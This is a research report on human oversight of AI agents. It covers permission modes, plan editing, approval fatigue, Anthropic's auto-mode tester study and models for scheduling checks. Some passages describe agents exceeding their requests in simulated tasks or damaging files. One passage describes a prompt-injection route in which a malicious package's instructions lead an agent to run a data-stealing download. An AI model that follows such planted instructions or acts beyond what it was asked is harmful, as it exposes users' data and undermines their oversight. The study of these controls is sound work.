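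Products differ most at the highest autonomy level. In the "Bypass" mode of Salesforce's agent for developers, every action runs regardless of the guardrails, according to Salesforce's *Permissions and Safety*. Claude Code's "bypass permissions" mode keeps more protection, because Anthropic lists several actions that no mode approves automatically. These include any action that matches a user's "ask" rule and any use of a connected service for which the organisation requires a prompt. A user who has written a rule to ask before payments is therefore still asked in Claude Code's bypass mode, but not in Salesforce's.

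Claude Code's plan mode is weaker when "bypass permissions" is available in an interactive terminal session, because the software no longer blocks edits while the agent is planning. The model is still instructed to plan without editing, but if it tries to edit a file anyway, the edit goes ahead without a permission prompt. A user who relies on plan mode to prevent early changes would have to start the session without that option.

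In VS Code, "Allow all" runs every tool call without confirmation. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* explains that a sandbox, if the user has turned it on, still restricts which files and network connections terminal commands can use. The sandbox doesn't cover every tool, so it can't replace all the prompts that "Allow all" removes.

A company may not want its employees to have the highest level of autonomy. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) announced in June that administrators could stop Copilot from skipping permission prompts, both in VS Code and on the command line. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* recommends the broader precaution of explicitly assigning a form of oversight to each sensitive kind of action, such as transferring money, deleting data or sending messages to outsiders. The forms can differ, but a designer who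 works through such a list is less likely to leave a payment to whichever control runs first.

### What deployed agents offer

*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, December 2025) analysed the interfaces of 22 agents. Each agent had to allow continuous interaction, work over several steps, use tools, and be either open to the public or documented in detail. Six were coding tools, and the rest included browser agents, research assistants and a design program. Nine came with academic papers, among them Cocoa and Magentic-UI, so the sample is weak evidence of which controls most people have.

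The researchers grouped screenshots of the interfaces into six design patterns:

- visible thoughts, plans and actions
- ways to interrupt the agent or take over from it
- a "watch mode", in which the user has to supervise work on sensitive sites
- rules that the user can customise
- an agent memory that the user can inspect and edit
- sandboxes that the interface shows to the user

Editable plans come under the first pattern and conditions for approval under the fourth. Autonomy dials have no pattern of their own. The closest example is auto-run, a setting in the code editor Cursor that lets the agent approve its own actions. The researchers say that the user's rules take priority over such settings. They don't count how many of the 22 agents have each pattern, so the survey shows that these controls exist but not how common they are.

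The catalogue of 30 products by Staufer and colleagues gives counts for some related controls at the end of 2025. Twenty products documented a way to pause or stop the agent, and five offered a watch mode. Four had no documented way to stop the agent even though it worked autonomously. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment.

The main change since then is that several products have added a middle position to the dial, in which a model answers many of the approval requests. Until April 2026, Codex users could choose only between frequent approvals and full access, according to Trębacz and colleagues. VS Code changed in a similar way. In March it began letting users choose Default, Bypass Approvals or Autopilot as the permission level for each session. Microsoft now lists Manual, Assisted and Allow all, and has made Autopilot a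 separate mode. With Assisted, a model assesses each tool call, and the user has to answer only if the model doesn't approve it. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on three of its subscription plans.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that the major agent platforms have independently moved beyond simple approve-or-reject gates. It finds growing support for graduated autonomy, in which operators choose among several forms of oversight based on the task's length and stakes.

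Editable plans have not advanced in the same way. The newer side panel of Claude in Chrome has dropped the plan that users could approve, and by default it now approves actions automatically after a safety check. Anthropic's guide doesn't explain why the plan was removed. Feng, Kim and colleagues had warned that developers might remove useful controls for convenience or under market pressure, and argued for regulation partly for that reason. The agent may still ask a question or two before it starts. If it didn't ask about "next Tuesday", the user in the trip example might not notice the wrong date until paying for the ticket, which Claude in Chrome leaves to the user in every mode.

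## What people catch and miss when they review plans and actions

The trip example assumed a user who reads everything carefully. Researchers measure how far real people fall short of that by planting errors in plans, prompts and finished work and counting how many people notice.

### An experiment with plans and actions

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people from an online panel used an AI assistant for six simulated everyday tasks. About half of them could edit the assistant's plan before it started, and the rest had to accept it. Within each half, some checked every action and could correct it, while the others had to accept whatever the assistant did. The four groups had 60 to 64 people each. Participants earned a £0.05 bonus for every good plan and every correct result.

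Three of the six plans had a flaw. In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions into one step, but the assistant could take only one action per step, so it would skip the second unless the user split the step. The credit card plan lacked a step for looking up the full card number, and the user had given only the last five digits. The plan for a television repair ended with a step that matched none of the assistant's tools. The other three plans were correct, but when the assistant carried out the one for a trip to Japan, it usually chose an itinerary that didn't fit the request.

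He and colleagues graded every plan from 1 to 5, before and after editing, and checked whether the assistant's actions led to the correct result.

| Task | Plan grade before editing | Average grade after editing | Correct results, no involvement | Correct, user edits plan | Correct, user checks actions | Correct, user does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
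| Credit card | 3 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Television repair | 3 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarm | 5 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Flights | 5 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Editing improved only one of the three flawed plans, the one for the currency task. Even there, almost nine in ten editors did not complete both transactions, although the tutorial had explained the rule of one action per step. Users who only checked actions could not fix this task, because they could correct an action the assistant proposed but could not add one the plan had left out.

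Checking actions helped with the trip to Japan, where users could see the wrong itinerary and choose another. Correct results rose from 6% to 23%, so most users still missed the error.

Editing made all three correct plans worse on average. Some decline was inevitable, because a plan with the top grade can't improve. The decline was greatest for the alarm, where correct results fell from 95% without user involvement to 75% when users edited the plan. Users pressed the delete button 394 times, compared with 183 additions and 126 splits, and some complained that the plans were too detailed. They may have deleted details that looked redundant but that the assistant needed, though He and colleagues don't report which edits made the plans worse.

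The users who did both got 56% of results correct on average, while the assistant alone got 54%. This difference is far too small to show a benefit.

### Why editing didn't calibrate trust

Participants also said, yes or no, whether they trusted each plan to lead to a correct outcome. He and colleagues counted trust as calibrated if someone trusted a correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. The average score was about 50% in all four groups. Half of the original plans were flawed, so a person who trusted all of them would score 50%.

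In the two groups that could not edit plans, an average of 87% of participants trusted the flawed plans and the same share trusted the correct ones, based on the published figures. Participants who could edit plans did no better, and they did significantly worse on the alarm task. He and colleagues think the flawed plans were convincing because they were well organised and covered most of the request. One participant "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

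The score is weak in one respect, because it compares people's trust with the experts' grade for the plan rather than with the assistant's results. The experts graded the credit card plan as flawed, but the assistant got the right result in 78% of runs without user involvement, so people who trusted that plan were less naive than their scores suggest. The result for the Japan plan was nearly always wrong, even though the experts had graded the plan as good.

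Trust in the finished result is a better measure, and participants were right to trust or distrust the result about 65% of the time. Again, checking actions made no significant difference. In the currency task, more than half of the participants who could not edit the plan trusted the result, even though one of the two transactions was missing.

In a standard questionnaire on mental load, users who edited plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and users who checked actions reported more effort. Both kinds of involvement lowered users' confidence in the assistant without making them better at telling when it was wrong.

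The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. About a third of its runs with a correct plan still failed, nearly all because it entered a wrong value or could not produce a valid action. Those error rates and the rule of one action per step are outdated, but people may still have difficulty with plausible text. If newer agents write better plans, users will have fewer flaws to fix, and more of the plans they edit will be good ones that they could make worse.

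But the experiment tested editable plans only as a way for users to proofread the agent's work. Participants worked from a task description that the assistant also had, so they had no knowledge of their own to add, unlike the user in the laptop charger example, who knew which shop to use. The result is therefore evidence against relying on users to find the agent's mistakes, but we can't conclude much from it about letting them tell the agent something it doesn't know.

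A designer could also help users read a plan more critically. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for writing tasks. Before judging the output, one group considered questions about the plan's unstated assumptions, a second considered what-if questions about how the result would change if a key step were different, a third considered both kinds, and a control group had no questions. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental load, but participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful. Combining both kinds brought no clear benefit. In the trip example, a question about assumptions might be which Tuesday the plan refers to.

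### One dangerous command among many

The largest experiment on approval prompts is one Anthropic published in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

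Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode, in which a model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. From these totals, we can calculate that testers and auto mode both rejected 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
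|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

In this test, human review added almost nothing to the model's check, perhaps because the commands that the model wrongly allowed also looked harmless to people. Testers refused only 5% of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Using both checks on every command would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

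The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed the same. This is the study's clearest sign of approval fatigue. But fatigue can't be the main reason the overall refusal rate was low, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on. Some may have brought the habit of approving from their ordinary work.

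The fall is also less certain than it looks. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different points and don't track anyone's attention over time. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers had seen 50 prompts or how it chose when to make the swap. If the testers who saw many prompts were also those who clicked fastest, part of the fall reflects differences between testers.

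### Objections to the tester study

Anthropic tested its own product and published the results in the announcement that auto mode would become the default. A vendor recorded the answers, which gives some protection against bias, but the announcement doesn't include the commands or the full data, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was.

The testers also worked in an environment made for the study, where they had no files of their own to lose. Someone who approves the deletion of a test folder might refuse to delete their own work, so the 13.6% is probably too low for people working on projects they care about. But real users may be in a hurry and may have answered such prompts for months, so the bias could be smaller than it seems.

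Anthropic reported how many dangerous commands the testers and auto mode stopped, but not how many harmless ones they stopped, so a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100% on this test. Auto mode probably didn't get its result by blocking indiscriminately, because Anthropic measured a false alarm rate of 0.4% in March, although it tested an earlier version on different actions.

The planted commands were clearly dangerous, which should make them relatively easy for an automated reviewer to catch. The 89% may not hold for actions that are harmful only because they go against what the user wanted. When Ji and colleagues tested an earlier version of the reviewer on requests with unclear limits, it let through most of the forbidden changes.

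The software developer Simon Willison responded to the study the day after it was published. He accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands got past auto mode, and he wants more independent verification, especially of Anthropic's results on prompt injection.

Willison describes a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files before running its tests. The download command looks like routine preparation but runs a second package that steals data. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this. A person reading the prompt would probably approve it too, so he prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

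Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice depends on reviewers being much more careful than the average tester in its study. It may be reasonable, since an engineer who expects one critical change is in a different situation from a tester clicking through dozens of routine prompts. The study didn't test the engineer's situation, so although it is strong evidence against asking about every action, it is weaker evidence against a rare prompt before a payment.

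### When people refuse more often

People did much better in an experiment with fewer prompts and plainer wording. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 11 actions that were necessary for the tasks and 7 that went beyond them, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

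Participants who had to approve every action refused 59.6% of the seven actions, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's study. 88% of them approved one harmless-looking action, a call to the airport to confirm the flight, but they refused 68% of the other six.

The prompts described each action in ordinary language, including the amount, recipient or data involved. More than a third of the actions went beyond the request, so participants had frequent reminders that refusing could be right. In a coding session with dozens of routine commands and one dangerous one, approval is nearly always correct. Yan's participants also saw only 18 prompts. Any of these differences could explain the better result, and the two studies also used different people and different kinds of harm. A participant who approved $12 of travel insurance may simply have wanted it.

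A second group answered ten prompts because a model had already allowed eight harmless actions. This group refused 54% of the actions that went beyond the request, no more than the group that answered 18 prompts. Removing a few routine prompts from a short session may barely improve people's attention, even if removing hundreds from a working day would improve it a lot.

A third group first set rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. For each, they chose "allow", "ask" or "never", much as a user would set an autonomy dial. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules but stopped only 40% of the actions that went beyond the request. After adjustment, that rate was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group that had to decide on every action.

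Most of the unwanted actions went ahead because participants approved them when asked, and only a tenth because of an "allow" rule. In 56 cases, a participant had told the researchers beforehand that an assistant should never do a certain thing, but had then set the rule to "ask". In 24 of those cases, the participant approved the action when asked. An "ask" rule therefore protects users only if they refuse the unwanted action when the request comes. The experiment can't explain why participants approved these actions, because the third group differed from the others in several ways and more than half of its members joined after the random assignment had ended, although the result was similar without them.

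### Fatigue and other reasons for approving

People were already inattentive to repeated requests before AI agents existed. Yan's review of earlier research cites evidence, including a 2012 study of Android phones, that people overlook or misunderstand permission requests. It also cites work showing that security warnings have to match how non-experts think about a danger, and that repeated privacy notices add up to a large burden. People can therefore miss a warning because they have stopped reading such messages or because they don't understand it.

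Research on industrial automation found a related problem, which *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) traces back to Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that automating routine work turns people into supervisors and takes away the practice they need to step in when the machine fails. Later studies found that people monitor a system less closely if it is usually reliable. An agent that seldom makes mistakes may therefore get less scrutiny when it does make one.

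*Waypoint* (2026) cites research that followed code reviewers over time and found that, as they saw more changes written by agents, they approved more of them and wrote fewer comments on individual lines. The reviewers may have become fatigued, they may have learned that the agents' changes were usually good, or the agents may have improved.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates how reviewer fatigue can make a guard less protective when it sends more actions for review. A guard that sends a reviewer five hundred actions a day has a worse outcome than one that sends five. This result comes from a model, not from an experiment with people.

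Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose an agent attempts ten dangerous actions. A guard that prompts constantly flags all ten, but a tired user refuses only 5% of them, which prevents 0.5 on average. A guard that prompts rarely flags only six, but an attentive user refuses 17% of those, which prevents about one. The second guard therefore prevents about twice as many dangerous actions despite missing four. This calculation probably exaggerates the advantage, because it assumes that the number of prompts caused the whole fall from 17% to 5%. Either guard achieves little if most people approve dangerous actions even when fresh.

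Reading an approval prompt carefully doesn't help if the prompt leaves out what the user needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent run without approval. In 31, the prompt gave a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in that script, so the user can't tell from the command alone whether it is safe.

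*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline instead of growing trust. A product that suggests a more permissive setting after many approvals may therefore be offering it to users who are tired or rushed and don't want less oversight.

People who approve an agent's actions quickly may still be supervising it in other ways. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that developers who watch the agent's output and interrupt when necessary review approval requests less closely, perhaps because they rely on watching instead. This works only while they are watching, and only 20% of the developers kept logs of the agent's actions or audited them afterwards.

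### Why users reject more plans than prompts

Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes the gap as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. The figures would look much the same if users examined both with equal care, but Anthropic's interpretation is plausible because a plan appears once per task, usually in readable sentences, and before the user has any work to lose.

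A plan contains many decisions and a prompt usually only one. Suppose a user objects to 3% of the agent's decisions, wherever they appear, and rejects any plan that contains at least one of them. If the objections are independent, the share of plans with n decisions that the user rejects is

1 − 0.97ⁿ.

For a plan with 16 decisions, this comes to 39%. Real plans vary in length and real objections aren't independent, but the example shows that the gap can arise without extra scrutiny.

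Rejection also means different things for plans and commands. A user who likes most of a plan may reject it to get one step changed, while refusing a command is more often a judgement on that command. Anthropic's figures don't separate plans that users abandoned from plans they sent back for a small revision. Users who ask for a plan may also be those who want to discuss the work.

A 3% refusal rate also isn't evidence of carelessness by itself. If only one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refused nothing else would refuse 0.1% of commands. Most of the 3% would then be harmless commands that the user didn't want for some other reason. Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. It earlier reported that users approved 93% of prompts, and the rise to 97% could be due to more fatigue, better agents or both.

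Planted errors are a better test because the researchers know which answers are wrong. In the experiment by He and colleagues, about 87% of the people who could not edit plans trusted the flawed ones. In Anthropic's study, about 86% of testers approved the dangerous command. The studies were so different that the similar numbers are a coincidence, but neither result suggests that people are good at finding errors. An experiment that planted the same mistake in a plan for one group and in a prompt for another would show whether people review plans more effectively.

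### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic's comparison of real Claude Code sessions avoids the artificial setting of the tester study, but it has other problems. It covers sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from account holders who had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of the harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 was a reversible change to a scratch file, 7 was damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company.

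The earlier figures, 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode, count sessions with an action of severity 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Users chose their own mode rather than being assigned one at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If they follow this advice, more of the riskiest work will happen in manual sessions, which could then contain more serious harm even if manual approval is better at preventing it.

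The published rates also cover only flagged sessions, so the two modes could rank differently across all sessions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the safety systems flag 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Serious unrequested harm would then turn up in 63 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 72 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, the opposite of the published order. Anthropic didn't publish the share of sessions flagged in each mode, so readers can't tell whether the order reverses.

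People didn't necessarily see the harmful actions in manual sessions either. In June, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Some of the harm in manual sessions may have come from commands that these rules allowed. If so, the comparison is partly between auto mode and no review. It is still fair for someone deciding which mode is safer in practice, but it doesn't measure how well people judge the prompts they see.

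The comparison agrees with the tester study, and the two have different weaknesses. Together they make it likely that auto mode prevents more harm than the average user does when clicking through prompts.

### Checking finished work

Some users skip plans and prompts and check only the result. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied how well people check results with Magentic-UI. Twelve employees of a large technology company, all familiar with agents, ran three tasks at once. They could also edit plans and take over the browser. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, 16 of 31 final results were wrong. One participant believed a log that listed three items in a shopping cart, although the browser showed only two.

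In a second study, 12 people judged whether the answers from finished tasks were correct. They found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary of the task's requirements. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's method was reasonable, which resembles the misplaced trust in plausible plans.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a third study, again with 12 people, participants found errors faster with the new display but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident than with the old display. Groups of 12 are too small for precise estimates, but these results suggest that a clearer display doesn't guarantee better judgement.

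To study where such checks go wrong, Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people with at least basic programming skills use a coding agent for six short tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed a visible test, and in two it passed the test but contained a hidden defect. Participants knew the test covered only basic functions. They found and fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). When they missed it, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

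In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory test. But only 40 of those checks concerned a risk specific to the task, and only 35 produced evidence that could reveal the defect. Participants recognised the problem in 30 of those cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects in other ways, one of them by reading the code.

In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not. Finding the defect took some understanding of what could go wrong, and the success rate rose with programming skill, from 17% for beginners to 57% for advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

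Participants fixed 28% of hidden defects before they saw how their first three solutions had turned out, and 51% afterwards. They recognised defects more often in the second round, but didn't check more often. Practice may account for some of the gain.

A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a failed test, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the pattern suggestive. One participant said the tasks felt too low-stakes to be worth much effort, which may also apply to Anthropic's testers.

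## How often an agent should stop for a check

People become less attentive as they get more prompts, so each check has to be worth the time and attention it takes. Researchers first worked out when a single question is worth asking, and later when checks are worth making in long tasks where one error can spoil all the work after it.

### When one question is worth asking

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft proposed that software should interrupt a user only if the expected benefit outweighs the disruption. He applied the rule in LookOut, a program that read each newly opened email and estimated how likely the user was to want to schedule a meeting. LookOut could then do nothing, ask the user or create the appointment.

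Each option has one value if the user wants the appointment and another if not. If p is the probability that the user wants it, the expected value of an option is

p × (value if wanted) + (1 − p) × (value if not wanted),

and the software picks the option with the highest result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Creating the appointment is then worth p, and doing nothing is worth 1 − p. Asking always leads to the right result but takes some effort, so it is worth 0.8. LookOut should do nothing if p is below 20%, ask between 20% and 80%, and act above 80%. If the user is busy with something else and a question is worth only 0.6, the range for asking shrinks to between 40% and 60%.

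LookOut's users could also set the two thresholds themselves, much like an autonomy dial.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language-model agents. The model estimates how likely each reading of a request is, simulates the possible answers to a question, and calculates how much better its choice would be on average once it had the answer. It asks only if that gain outweighs the burden of asking. In the trip example, suppose the agent has a 30% chance of having the wrong Tuesday, and a wrong ticket would waste €200. A question that settles the date is then worth €60 on average. For a €2 bus ticket, the same question would be worth 60 cents, and the user might prefer that the agent guess.

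An agent that asks whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level would treat both tickets alike. In Dong and colleagues' tests, which included guessing an animal and diagnosing an illness, their method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The method depends on a good estimate of the drawbacks of asking, which include the user's effort. *LHAW* (2026) adds that work may stop until the answer arrives, and that users lose trust in an agent that asks too much.

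### How people look for an agent's errors

Horvitz's rule treats each decision separately. In a long task, an error in step 3 may ruin steps 4 to 12, so the value of a check after step 3 depends on when the next check comes. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) extend the question to such tasks. Engineers face a similar problem when deciding how often to inspect a railway track.

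The researchers began by watching eight people use three agents (Manus, ChatGPT Agent and Browser Use) on five tasks, such as planning a trip, filling a shopping cart and playing the cooking game Overcooked. Participants checked every step of the first task and only the end result of the others. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. Six said that being able to take over at any time still left them unsure when to look. One participant said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself".

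Participants usually dealt with errors in four stages. They compared the final screen with what they had wanted (confirmation). If it looked wrong, they went through the steps from the beginning to find the first error (diagnosis). They then told the agent what to change (correction), and the agent repeated the work from that step on (redoing). All 40 trials reached confirmation, 35 reached diagnosis and 33 reached correction.

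Zhou and colleagues built their model on this cycle, with four assumptions:

- A result is clearly right or wrong.
- The user doesn't know the task well and so inspects the steps in order.
- After an error, every later step is wrong too until someone corrects it.
- If a step passes a check, all earlier steps were right.

The eight participants already provided some exceptions. One agent chose a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport links, which isn't clearly wrong. Two experienced Overcooked players skipped straight to the key moments. The third assumption is also too strict for some agents. *When to Intervene?* (2026) finds that agents sometimes recover from their own errors, and that information available when the error occurs helps predict whether they will. An early check is less useful when the agent is likely to recover.

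The model also assumes that the user notices every error at a check. In five of the 40 trials, participants missed an existing error. The programmers tested by Dissanayake and colleagues did much worse, fixing only 39% of hidden defects. The model's schedule could therefore be quite wrong for a user who often misses errors.

### Calculating the expected time

Suppose the user has verified the first i of N steps, and the next check comes after step j. Let c be the time for the check, d the time to inspect one step while looking for an error, and r the time the agent needs to redo one step. The expected remaining time is

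T(i, j) = c + P(i, j) · V(j) + Σ Q(i, m) · [(m − i)d + (j − m + 1)r + V(m − 1)],

where the sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j. P(i, j) is the probability that all of these steps are right, and Q(i, m) is the probability that step m is the first wrong one. V(i) is the smallest T(i, j) for any choice of j, or in other words the expected time with the best schedule from step i onwards. V(N) is zero because the task is finished.

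The formula adds up the possible outcomes of the next check, on which the user always spends c. If every step is right, the task continues from step j. If step m is the first wrong one, the user inspects the steps up to m and the agent redoes steps m to j. The redone steps can fail again, so the task continues with only the first m − 1 steps verified.

The formula leaves out the agent's first run through the steps, which takes the same time under any schedule. Zhou and colleagues include the user's correction time in their version but drop it when they calculate the schedule, because users have to fix every error no matter when they check.

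Each V depends on the values for later steps, so the program works backwards. It first finds the expected time when only the last step is left, then uses that to compare the options when two steps are left, and so on back to the first step.

A task with two steps is small enough to solve by hand. Let each step succeed with probability p, and set c, d and r to 1. Once the user has verified step 1, one check remains, and if step 2 is wrong the user inspects it, the agent redoes it and the user checks again:

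V(1) = 1 + (1 − p)[1 + 1 + V(1)], so V(1) = (3 − 2p)/p.

At a success rate of 85%, V(1) is 1.53. If the user checks each step, steps 1 and 2 each add that amount, for a total of about 3.06 units.

With one check at the end, call the expected time E:

E = 1 + (1 − p)(1 + 2 + E) + p(1 − p)[2 + 1 + V(1)].

If step 1 is wrong, the user inspects one step, the agent redoes both steps, and the user checks both again. If only step 2 is wrong, the user inspects two steps and the agent redoes one. At 85%, the equation becomes 0.85E = 2.03, so E is about 2.39 and the single check is faster.

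At a 50% success rate, V(1) is 4, so checking each step takes 8.0 units. For the single check, 0.5E = 4.25, so E is 8.5 units, and checking each step is now slightly faster. The two schedules take equally long when p + p² = 1, at a success rate of about 61.8%.

In longer tasks, the best schedule is often between checking every step and checking only at the end. Zhou and colleagues illustrate their method with five steps that have success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, again with each time parameter equal to 1. According to the formula, the user should check after steps 2 and 5, which takes 7.51 units on average, compared with 8.96 for checking every step and 9.68 for checking only at the end.

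The paper's published illustration shows a different schedule, in which a user who has verified step 2 checks again after step 3. The formula gives 3.72 units for that choice and 3.22 for going straight to the end, so the illustration seems to contain a mistake. If the schedules in the experiment had the same mistake, participants tested a reasonable schedule but perhaps not the fastest one.

### The experiment with 48 people

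Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people from a university community supervise a simulated agent in three domains. In each domain, participants supervised one task with confirm-at-end and another with the model's checkpoints. The two tasks had different content but an error in the same place. The errors came from real agents' failures, such as not replacing an out-of-stock item.

| Domain | Steps | Success rate per step | Time to redo a step | Time saved with checkpoints |
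|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 20 seconds | 17.4% |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 10 seconds | 7.5% |
| Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 10 seconds | 15.6% |

The average time fell by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. Checkpoints reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early in the task and by about 2% when it came in the middle. When the error came late, they increased the time by 4.5%, because the earlier checks had found nothing and there was little work to redo.

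With checkpoints, participants spent more time on confirmation overall, but 17% less on diagnosis and 22% less on redoing work. Each confirmation was 38% shorter because participants had to consider only the latest steps. Some said that with a single check at the end, they didn't know where to start looking.

Afterwards, 39 of the 48 participants preferred the checkpoints, 7 preferred confirm-at-end and 2 had no preference. Most (77%) disagreed that checkpoints disrupted their work. One participant wanted more checks for elaborate tasks like planning a trip, and only a final check for adding groceries to a cart. Many others also considered shopping trivial, but the agent often failed at it, so users may find a schedule of checks based on real error rates excessive.

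### Why the saving may be different in practice

Six of each person's seven trials contained a planted error. The average saving in practice would probably be smaller, because at the success rates in the table about a third of runs would contain no error, and extra checks only add time to those runs. But the experiment also spread errors fairly evenly across the task, whereas in practice the first error is more likely to come early. Under the model, 46% of image-editing runs with an error have the first one in the first third of the steps, and only 22% have it in the last third. Early errors favour checkpoints, so the two biases partly cancel out.

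A bigger problem is that the model treats a second of waiting as equal to a second of checking. The agent's work made up 78% of the average trial, and confirmation and diagnosis together 22%. A user who does other work while the agent runs gains less from a shorter run and has to come back for every check. For that user, c should be larger and r smaller, and both changes favour fewer checks.

Participants probably didn't sit through all of the waiting. Seven trials of average length would take about 29 minutes, but sessions lasted about 15, so some of the agent's running time must have been calculated rather than waited through, in which case the preferences don't fully reflect how the waiting would feel.

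The 39 votes show that people who had just seen an agent make mistakes in nearly every trial preferred a few planned checks to a single one at the end. They don't show that people would choose checkpoints over approving a plan, using an action guard or checking every step, because the experiment had no groups that used those controls.

Zhou and colleagues compared the model's schedule with random ones in a simulation. The random schedules averaged from about one check per task to one per step, and they simulated 5,000 runs of each version. Very few checks led to a lot of repeated work, while very many took up too much time. The model's schedule was slightly faster than the best random one in all three domains. But the simulation uses the model's own assumptions, and evenly spaced checks would have been a harder test than random placement, which is easy to beat.

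### As agents become more reliable

In a simulated 16-step image-editing task, the model places a check after almost every step if each step succeeds 70% of the time or less. The number of checks falls quickly as the success rate rises above 80%, and at 99% only the final check remains. If some steps are riskier, the checks cluster around those steps.

A rough approximation shows why. If the user checks every n steps, the checks take c/n per step. An error occurs in a share 1 − p of the steps, and on average makes the user inspect, and the agent redo, about half of the interval, which adds (1 − p)(d + r)n/2 per step. The total is smallest when

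n = √(2c / [(1 − p)(d + r)]).

In the simulation, a check takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 3 and redoing one takes 10. With these times, the best interval between checks is about 4 steps at a success rate of 91%, 12 at 99% and 39 at 99.9%. A tenfold drop in errors therefore only roughly triples the interval, and a 400-step task at 99.9% would still have about ten checks. Agents that improve but also take on longer tasks may need as many checks per task as before.

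Many systems in use stop more often than that. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in.

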